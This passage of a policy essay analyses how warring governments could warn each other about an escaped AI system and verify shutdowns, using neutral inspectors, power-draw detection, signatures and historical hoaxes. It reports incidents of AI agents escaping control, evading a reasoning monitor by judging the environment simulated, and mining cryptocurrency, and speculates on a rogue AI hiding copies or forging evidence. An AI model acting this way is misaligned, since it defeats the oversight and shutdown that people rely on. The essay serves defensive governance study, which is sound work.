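Assessing a warning is harder to speed up, because B has to search its machines and judge an enemy's motives. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. B could adopt a similar rule for computers it can spare. Using it for its army's supply system would be reckless, because an enemy could then switch the system off by sending a convincing warning.

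B could decide in advance who may order a shutdown. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes an American bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. But legal authority does not make a shutdown quick. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single switch that turns them off.

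A hurried clean-up can also fail. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service that its agents had been using to communicate, without understanding what the agents were doing. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and using the internet again.

Detection was the longest stage in most of the 2026 incidents, and an agreement between enemies would do little to shorten it because it depends on each side's own monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour behind its incidents, but monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

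Simpler tools may also help. CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing* cites a firewall at the Chinese company Alibaba that caught a model using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The article promotes its author's own monitoring standard, but AISI's experience supports him, since general network monitoring also caught AISI's agents.

### When a slow channel still helps

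Speed probably matters less than these calculations suggest, because an AI that has stayed hidden for months is unlikely to be doubling every hour. Rapid growth is easy to notice, and Slammer was noticed because it overloaded networks. A system that doubles weekly grows by only 5 per cent during a twelve-hour relay.

A slow warning could also expose copies that had stopped spreading. Moore and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated worm could have infected every machine it could reach and then gone quiet. Defenders would have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. Even if B received A's file fingerprints a week late, it could use them to search for dormant copies. The two governments could also use a slow channel to agree several days ahead on a shutdown, so that neither side's copies could reinfect the other's machines.

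A system that spreads slowly can still do harm quickly, since one copy in the right place may be enough. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. A hidden system that learned of a planned shutdown might also start copying itself much faster.

Each country would need its own automatic defences against a system that doubles in an hour or less, as Moore and colleagues concluded about worms. Many network operators began blocking the Slammer worm within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every vulnerable machine. They could block it with little disruption because its traffic was distinctive and used a channel that few people needed. An AI that moved through ordinary web traffic would be much harder to stop without cutting off everyone else.

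## How a neutral body could check a claimed detection or a promised shutdown

After a warning, B can search its own computers, but it would need an outsider to check A's claim that nobody is running the system and A's promise to shut down its copies. A would like the same assurance about B. The closest wartime precedent is from October 2022, when Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material.

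### The dirty bomb inspection

On 23 October Russian state media reported that Ukraine had almost finished the bomb and planned to use it to accuse Russia of a nuclear attack. Russia's defence minister called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts the same day. According to *Six Days in October*, a chronology by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States, Britain and France rejected the story at once. Some Western officials feared that Russia wanted an excuse to use a nuclear weapon.

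Ukraine responded on 24 October with a written request for inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In *Safeguards Inspectors to Visit Two Nuclear Locations in Ukraine* (2022), the IAEA confirmed that its inspectors already visited both sites in question regularly and had found nothing undeclared at one of them a month earlier. The new inspections had begun by 31 October, the IAEA said. On 3 November the IAEA (2022) announced that inspectors had finished at three sites: a research institute in Kyiv, an ore-processing plant in Zhovti Vody and a rocket factory in Dnipro. They had gone wherever they wanted and found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. They also took environmental samples for laboratories to analyse.

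On 9 November a Russian delegate at the United Nations praised the agency's professionalism but said that Ukraine's capacity to build a dirty bomb was "not limited to the inspected facilities", according to TASS's *Russia urges IAEA to continue ‘dirty bomb’-related inspections*. A week later another Russian diplomat said that two inspectors had spent only a few hours on the job, according to TASS's *Russia to wait for results of IAEA’s samples taken in Ukraine*. On 17 November the agency adopted a resolution that welcomed the findings (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine* (2022) quotes the text). Russia rejected the conclusion, The Jerusalem Post reported. The delegate's objection had some merit, since inspectors cannot clear a whole country by clearing individual buildings.

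The inspection probably did not end the crisis either. CSIS dates Russia's last explicit warning to 28 October, before the agency had reported anything. Ukraine's invitation may have made the accusation less useful to Russia. Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity* reports that President Putin himself called for inspections on 27 October, three days after Ukraine had asked for them. American officials later gave some of the credit to pressure from India and China.

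Even so, eleven days from accusation to finding is very fast for a war, and the accusation was unusually easy to check. The sites were known, and nuclear work leaves traces that sampling can detect afterwards. Ukraine was innocent, or at least confident that it would be cleared, and wanted inspectors to visit. The agency already had trained inspectors, laboratories and recent records of normal conditions. At Olenivka that summer, by contrast, a UN mission never reached the prison.

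An AI inspection would also start from known sites, because A could name the machines that worried it. But B might well refuse to let anyone in, someone might destroy the evidence by wiping a disk, and no agency does this kind of inspection.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

A makes several claims in its message to B, and evidence that supports one of them may be useless for another.

| Claim | Evidence | What handing it over could reveal |
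|---|---|---|
| The system is running | A copy of the software; records of what it did | Little, unless the model belongs to A |
| It is on particular computers | File fingerprints; traffic records; power readings | How far A can see into B's networks |
| Nobody controls it | Logs of commands; messages between copies; interviews with staff | Secret programmes and the people who work on them |
| Whose it was | Comparison with known models | A developer's private model |

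Since B would be wary of opening a copy of the software from A, each government could send the copy it had found to the neutral state, C, on a drive carried by courier. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, so the files would fit. C's engineers could run both copies on computers with no network connection, see whether they tried to spread, and tell the two governments whether they had found the same thing. The risk for C is that its laboratory would be one more place from which the system might escape.

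A gives up the least by sharing file fingerprints. Traffic records could show when the system arrived and where it went next, but they are easy to forge, so C would need a way to check that neither side had edited them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent such editing. Taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world calculate fingerprints of everything that passes. They send only the fingerprints to an outside checker, while the operator keeps the data. The checker can later demand the data behind any fingerprint, and if the operator has changed it, the data will not match the fingerprint. A separate secure facility examines the data, so the checker never reads it. The design also uses passive optical splitters, which let each side watch the equipment it does not trust.

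The checker could pick fingerprints at random. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one with this probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. A rogue AI might account for far fewer records, and if only one in a million involved it, the same checks would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. A's warning would help a great deal, because C would then know which times and addresses to ask about. But somebody would have had to install the taps before the war, and so far the system is only a design. It also would not cover computers that the operator had not declared.

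### Showing that nobody is in control

Of the four claims, "nobody controls it" would be the hardest to check. C could disprove it by finding a commander's instructions in the logs, but finding none would not prove it, because the commander may have used another route, or given the system a goal months ago and left it alone. Somani and colleagues point out that methods for detecting a loss of control depend mainly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little validation by independent evaluators. In a war, B would therefore have to rely on the word of A or of a company in A.

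C could check the narrower claim that A's engineers tried to stop the system and it carried on, because there should be a record of both. C could also compare A's logs with B's. Gomez and colleagues describe incidents in which no single party can see both how a danger arose and what harm it did, and an AI spread across two warring states would be an extreme example. A pattern that meant nothing in one set of logs might be obvious in the two together. If every copy in both countries began taking instructions from one address shortly before an offensive, for example, neither government would have much doubt about what that meant.

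Interviews might help too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance with AI rules. One is built into the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The methods that rely on people need the least preparation, but they would be much harder to use between enemies. A government at war would treat a whistleblower as a traitor and would be very reluctant to let foreigners question the staff of its military AI programme.

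The neutral body can leave the question of ownership until later. B can disconnect a system without knowing who built it, and an accusation would make B less likely to cooperate. Knowing who built it could also mislead, because anyone can download an open model. In Palisade's tests, for example, the files that a commercial model left on a victim's machine did not identify the attacker.

If the question did matter later, C would have to compare the rogue copy with models that companies guard closely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss chips with a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's data. They propose using these chips to confirm that evaluators have tested the model a developer actually uses, and the chips would also suit this comparison. They doubt that existing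 chips could withstand an attack by a determined state.

### Proof that a machine is off

It is much easier to check that a known machine has no power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, treats complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when subtler checks leave doubt, partly because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. Barnett suggests that rival states could let each other's inspectors confirm that chips have no power.

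An inspector would need a list of the machines, a meter and some seals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that one H100, a widely used AI chip, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. It would be hard to hide a running H100 from an inspector with a meter. The paper also notes that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence, and so easier to share. That may be less true in wartime, when an enemy could use the data to identify data centres to bomb.

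A could also easily check for itself whether the twelve addresses in its message had stopped sending traffic. But if they had, B might only have blocked traffic to A and left the machines running.

The harder case is a site that B will not turn off completely because it handles supplies for the army. C would then have to confirm that the AI had stopped while ordinary work continued. Researchers have begun to test whether they can tell what a chip is doing from its electricity use. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one advanced chip. From five-second recordings, they could tell with 97 per cent accuracy whether the chip was training an AI model, running one or doing something else.

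Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work. The detector flagged anything unfamiliar, including at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches in which the chip was secretly training a model.

These results are impressive, but an escaped AI would cause two problems for the method. First, both studies looked for hidden training, whereas a rogue copy would mostly just run, as a legitimate model does. Neither study tried to tell an authorised model from an unauthorised one doing similar work. Second, Kimpson's detector needs a clean recording of normal activity. When Kimpson slipped 18 stretches of training into the 340 used to set the alarm level, the detector missed one form of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. If the rogue AI was already on B's chips when the inspectors made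 their recording, the detector would probably accept it as normal.

B might also object to the sensor itself. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals from computers to recover the design of AI models and even the text that users had typed.

Methods for checking a whole building are less advanced. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) relies on simulated data for lack of real measurements. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses the simpler question of how much computing, at most, a given power reading could conceal. That figure would be useful at a site that B said was almost idle.

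### The copies that nobody can find

None of these methods would find a copy on a machine that nobody had listed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden computers are the weakest point of any agreement to control AI hardware. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips by its large cooling equipment, but one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive features. But if a government is actively hiding its computers, inspectors cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. On the order of a million advanced chips may have no traceable owner.

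Those figures come from research on a different problem, mostly how to stop governments and companies from secretly training powerful models. Such training takes a great many chips, and Baker and colleagues, for example, consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. But a finished model can run on just a few chips, as Barnett points out, so a rogue AI could survive in places where this research does not propose monitoring.

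Inspectors could expect more help from B than from a state cheating on a training agreement, which wants its computers to stay hidden. B would presumably want to be rid of a rogue AI, so its own engineers would search alongside the inspectors, at least until its generals considered using a captured copy as a weapon.

A's message adds to that temptation by asking B to keep the disks as evidence. Asking B to erase them would not help, since B could copy them first. Barnett calls it an unsolved problem to prove that someone has deleted every copy of a model. C could instead seal the disks in a room with two locks and give B one key, which would at least account for the known copies.

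### A certificate for a paired shutdown

C could also act as guarantor, as Algeria did in 1981 when it certified the hostages' departure and so released Iran's money. Suppose that A and B each deposit a large sum with C's central bank, and that C has inspectors at the listed sites in both countries. The exchange might go like this:

1. The inspectors match each machine's serial number to the agreed list and report that they are ready.
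2. At 18:00 the operators in A and B disconnect the network cables, then cut the power.
3. The inspectors read the meters and seal the cables and disks.
4. C tells both governments the same thing at the same moment: either every listed machine is off, or it names the sites where one is not.
5. C returns part of each deposit for every week that the seals stay intact.

The weekly payments are necessary because a shutdown, unlike the hostages' release, is easy to undo. B could restore power to a machine in minutes. Even then, money might not be enough, because a government that expected to win a battle by switching its supply system back on would probably give up the deposit.

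Counting the copies of the AI is a more serious difficulty. Algeria knew there were 52 hostages, so it could have withheld its certificate if only 50 had boarded the plane. C would not know whether there were twelve copies or 1,200. It could truthfully certify that twelve machines had been without power since 18:00, but neither C nor B could certify that B was free of the system.

B's deposit should depend only on things that B controls and C can see: whether the listed machines are off, whether the seals are intact, and whether inspectors can get in. If the AI turned up again in B a week after the shutdown, B might have cheated, or its engineers might have missed a copy, or a new one might have arrived from a third country. A rule that took B's deposit whenever the AI reappeared would punish an honest government for bad luck and give it a reason to conceal what it found.

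Inspectors would also have little time. The IAEA needed about a week to begin its inspections in Ukraine, even though it had staff and procedures in place and the host wanted them there. A's message allows nine hours. Unless C already had people near the sites, A and B would have to shut down on each other's word and be inspected afterwards. That may be less reckless than it sounds, because if A found out that B had left its machines on, A could turn its own back on after losing a few days' use of them. A's promise not to attack is different because nobody can certify it in advance, and B could not undo the damage if A broke it.

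### Who has the skill, and who would let them in

Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify who would run the checks. Simple inspections need little expertise. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas most of the more technical methods need years of development. Studying a captured AI or reading its logs requires specialists, who are concentrated in a few countries.

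Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and, from its own incident in July 2026, has direct experience of stopping agents that had got out of hand. But its staff are British officials, and an enemy of the United States would probably see them more as American allies than as scientists. Singapore's institute would be acceptable to more governments.

Others work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its employees. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove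 confidential information and ask for delays. Barnett recommends that governments consider something similar, with permanent inspectors modelled on those of the American nuclear regulator.

These evaluators know how a company's systems behave on an ordinary day, which C's inspectors would not. The IAEA had the same advantage in Ukraine, where it had inspected one of the sites a month before. If an American company's model escaped during a war, the company's resident evaluators could probably say sooner than anyone whether it had lost control of the model. But B might not believe them, because they work at the company's invitation, most of them live in the country B is fighting, and their own government could press them to keep quiet or to report what they saw in B.

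Governments have often objected to inspectors from hostile countries. In 1997 Iraq expelled the American members of a UN weapons inspection team, and the United Nations withdrew most of the others in response. Russians and Ukrainians did search grain ships together off Istanbul, but the ships belonged to neither army and held only food. The United States and the Soviet Union also admitted each other's inspectors to nuclear sites under the START treaties, which Barnett cites as a precedent for AI, but they were at peace and had years to negotiate. Barnett expects that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible, let alone talks on inspection.

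A belligerent would be unlikely to admit an enemy evaluator to a military data centre. It might accept engineers from a neutral country if any had the right training, which they could get by working alongside the resident evaluators in peacetime. Alternatively, the evaluators could stay in their own countries. If A and B were at war and C were neutral, evaluators in A would examine A's systems and send their findings to C, whose engineers would question the evaluators and look for gaps. B would still be relying on people from an enemy country, but a neutral country would at least have tested their account.

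## Forged warnings and false alarms

A's message gives B nine hours, but inspectors would need days to arrive. B would therefore have to decide whether to switch machines off while it still doubted the warning. The warning could mislead B in four ways.

| What has gone wrong | Invented example | Would proof of the sender's identity expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forges the sender | A criminal gang writes to B in A's name | Yes |
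| The sender lies | A wants B's supply system off before an offensive | No |
| The sender is honestly wrong | A's engineers mistake an ordinary testing tool for a rogue AI | No |
| A third party stages the evidence | Another state, or the rogue AI itself, plants false traces | No |

### The hoax call of 2008

On the evening of 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a man called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and introduced himself as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against those behind the attacks. Pakistan's air force then spent about a day on its highest alert, flying patrols with live ammunition.

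Zardari's staff were supposed to handle such calls by writing down the number and the message, consulting the foreign ministry and the high commission, and then calling back. They skipped all of this because of the tension that night. The same caller also tried to reach the US Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, but could not get past the American checks. Rice later rang the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he denied having spoken to Zardari. She acted as a neutral relay would, since she could reach both governments and each had some reason to believe her.

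The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reported that Pakistan's information minister insisted the call came from "a verified official phone number" at the Indian foreign ministry. But callers can fake the number a phone displays. A year later Dawn identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant with a mobile phone in a Karachi prison cell, according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*.

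American diplomatic cables quoted by The Hindu record a second, more innocent error. On 1 December an Indian foreign ministry official told American diplomats that Mukherjee had indeed called Zardari. She corrected herself two days later. The American ambassador suspected that she had drawn the wrong conclusion from talking points prepared in case Zardari phoned. Even a perfect system for identifying senders would not have caught the mistake, because she was who she said she was and such a system cannot show whether a message is true.

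### Voices, faces and introductions

AI has since made impersonation much easier. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 someone posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, using an AI-generated voice and a false account on the messaging app Signal. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise* (Beltran, 2026) describes a fake prime minister of Singapore who helped thieves take US$3.8 million by joining a Zoom call. Singapore is a plausible relay for AI warnings, so B could not safely act on a video call that appeared to come from Singapore's prime minister either.

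The FBI warns in a notice that criminals can now generate fake video during a live conversation. It still suggests looking for odd hands and shadows, but its *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) gives more useful advice, which is to find the person's number independently and call it, and to agree on a secret word beforehand.

Impostors can deceive people without AI if someone respectable introduces them. Biddle (2026), in *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters Into Thinking They Were Speaking to Ukrainian Official*, reported that two Russian comedians had talked for 17 minutes with three of OpenAI's national security staff while posing as the head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service. According to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials*, they had first contacted a real Ukrainian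 official in San Francisco, who offered to arrange the meeting. The official apparently acted in good faith. A neutral relay could make the same mistake if it vouched for a sender it had not checked.

The pair had also fooled President Andrzej Duda of Poland. On the night in November 2022 when a missile landed in a Polish village, they reached him between his calls with other leaders and spoke to him for seven and a half minutes, posing as President Emmanuel Macron of France, according to the Chinese news report *两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长，与OpenAI高管对话，大谈提供军事AI可能* (红星新闻, 2026). As in Islamabad in 2008, the crisis probably made an urgent call from a foreign leader easier to believe.

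### How a relay could prove who sent a message

The usual way to detect a forged warning is a digital signature. Before the war, A creates two linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to B and to the neutral state C. When A sends a warning, its computer calculates a fingerprint of the text and signs it with the private key. B uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text. If anyone changes even one network address on the way, the check fails, so B does not have to trust C's staff or cables. A reference number and date inside the signed text let B detect an old warning that an enemy has sent again.

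A signature proves only that somebody used A's key. During the attempted coup in Tokyo in 1945, Major Hatanaka stamped a false order with the seal of the general he had just shot. A rogue AI inside A's government network might find the key there and sign any message with it. A should keep the key on a device with no network connection that two officials must operate together.

The mathematics behind signatures can also fail. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that neither the companies nor the US government had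 named the affected standards, or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cyber security agency would not name them either, but confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the findings would help someone forge a signature. According to Anthropic, the findings do not affect the American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, and a new relay should use them from the start. The relay could also require a second signature based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. AI helped find these weaknesses, so a capable rogue AI might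 find others that nobody has reported.

Codes exchanged in advance avoid this risk, because they do not depend on a mathematical problem staying hard. Suppose A and B each hold the same sealed list of random numbers. To authenticate a message, A takes the next two unused numbers, a and b, writes the message as a number m, and calculates a tag:

tag = (a × m + b) mod p

Here p is a prime number larger than any possible message, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. B does the same calculation and compares the answers. An enemy who intercepts the message and alters it has to guess the new tag, with a one in p chance of being right, however powerful its computers are. Each pair of numbers can be used only once.

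C's couriers could deliver the lists in sealed diplomatic bags. A courier might take a day or more to reach an enemy capital, which is too slow for many warnings but acceptable for next month's codes. C should not keep a copy, or it could write messages in either government's name. B has the same numbers as A, so it could also invent a warning and claim that A had sent it, and C could not tell from the tag alone which of them wrote it. Signatures avoid this problem because only someone with A's private key could produce A's signature.

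The last check is a call-back. B telephones C on a number it held before the war, and C contacts A the same way. Each official reads out the reference number and the fingerprint of the text. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed the hoax in Islamabad before any aircraft took off.

### Staged evidence at the 2018 Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, just before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a worm took down the organisers' website, Wi-Fi and display screens. It also stopped the lifts at a nearby ski resort. Security experts soon disagreed about who had made the worm, which became known as Olympic Destroyer. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist by the Russian security company Kaspersky, recounts that one firm saw links to Chinese hackers, another found similarities to North Korean code, and newspapers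 pointed to Russia. Microsoft said the worm used a known attack technique, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm it.

The best clue was a hidden record called a Rich header. Microsoft's programming tools leave one in most of the programs they build, listing which tools and versions the programmer used. The part of the worm that wiped files had exactly the same header as a program made by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Kaspersky's database contained no other match. The company's analysts noticed the match on 13 February but did not announce it, because it seemed too good to be true.

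They then compared the header with the program itself. According to the header, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, an old set of tools. But the program began with code that only the 2010 version produces, and it referred to a Windows component that did not exist when version 6 came out. Securelist concludes that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. A second sample supported this. The attackers seem to have built it in a hurry after the attack had started, to remove a 60-minute delay, and they had apparently forgotten to fake its header, which was genuine.

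Kaspersky did not establish who was responsible. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, and accused two of them of developing parts of the worm (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*, 2020). Prosecutors also alleged in the indictment that the hackers designed the code to look like the work of Lazarus, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

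A Russian company thus exposed a false trail that American prosecutors later blamed on Russian officers. Readers did not have to trust the company, because anyone with the files could repeat the comparison. A should likewise send B evidence that B's engineers can test. The second sample also gives C a reason to collect copies from both countries, since a forger may have been careless in only one of them.

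None of this would reassure B within an afternoon, and a more careful forger might have left no contradiction to find. A rogue AI might also stage evidence itself. It might edit logs so that B switches off harmless machines, perhaps including those searching for it, or plant traces of A's hacking tools so that B mistakes an honest warning for part of an attack.

### When B should act on a doubtful warning

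B does not have to be sure that a warning is true. Let p be the probability that it is, C the cost of a needless shutdown (here a number, not the neutral state), and L the cost of ignoring a true warning, beyond what the shutdown itself would have cost. Shutting down costs B (1 − p) × C on average, and ignoring the warning costs p × L. Acting is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 4, B should shut down its machines only if it thinks the warning has more than a 20 per cent chance of being true. If B gives A's warning a 10 per cent chance, its expected loss is 0.9 from shutting down and 0.4 from ignoring the warning, so it should leave the machines on. B might give the warning an even lower chance because of A's record. Ukraine would hardly have given a Russian warning 10 per cent after Russia's claims in October 2022 about a dirty bomb and a drone launched from a grain ship.

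Now suppose a neutral body checks the evidence and confirms 90 per cent of true warnings but also 10 per cent of false ones. Of every 100 warnings, ten are true and 90 are false. The neutral confirms nine of the true ones and nine of the false ones, so a confirmed warning has a 50 per cent chance of being true. That is well above the threshold, so B should act. If the neutral does not confirm the warning, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

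Without the check, B would ignore all 100 warnings and lose 40 units from the ten true ones. With it, B would lose nine units on needless shutdowns and four on the one true warning the neutral missed. The check therefore saves 27 units, and is worthwhile if the delay loses B no more than that.

The 10 per cent error rate may be realistic for honest mistakes, but a government that stages evidence will choose evidence likely to fool the neutral. If half of the false warnings got through, the neutral would confirm 45 of them along with nine true ones. A confirmed warning would then have only a 17 per cent chance of being true, so B should ignore it.

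The harm from a needless shutdown (C) also depends on why the warning was false. B loses a few hours of computing if A made an honest mistake, but might lose a battle if A lied in order to attack while B's supply system was off. If C is 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 71 per cent, and even the neutral's confirmation would not be enough to justify a shutdown.

### What might stop a government from lying

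A paired shutdown discourages false warnings because A gains little by tricking B into switching off machines if A must switch off machines that matter as much to it. But A could offer computers that it hardly uses, or time the shutdown for a week when B needs its computers far more than A does. To prevent this, the neutral would have to know which systems each army depended on, and neither army would tell it. An honest government with one infected machine might also have nothing of equal value to switch off.

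The neutral could tell B how far it believed the warning and publish its findings afterwards, which would put its own reputation at risk. If A were proven to have lied, it might then lose a channel that it also needed for prisoners. But a government that expected to win the war within a month might not care about its reputation at all. The neutral would probably become more cautious, and if it feared embarrassment it might hold back a true warning until it felt certain. It would also have to tell lies from mistakes and forgeries, and governments do not always wait for that before blaming each other. After the 2008 hoax, India accused Pakistan of leaking the story, according to Reuters' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008).

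Starting with less disruptive requests seems more promising. A could first ask B to search for the file fingerprints, then to cut the suspect machines' outside connections for an hour, and finally to turn them off. If B loses 0.1 by cutting the connections and this prevents half the harm, the threshold is below 5 per cent. B should then cut them on its original 10 per cent estimate, before any neutral has checked the warning. A also gains much less by lying.

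Small steps take time, though, which would be dangerous if the AI were doubling every hour. A hidden system might also notice the search and move elsewhere before the shutdown. Small requests also make it easier to raise false alarms. A could send several a week to learn which machines B rushed to protect, or until B's engineers stopped taking them seriously. The two sides could agree on a monthly limit for unconfirmed warnings, but a liar could use up its quota as easily as an honest government could, and the next warning after that might be true.
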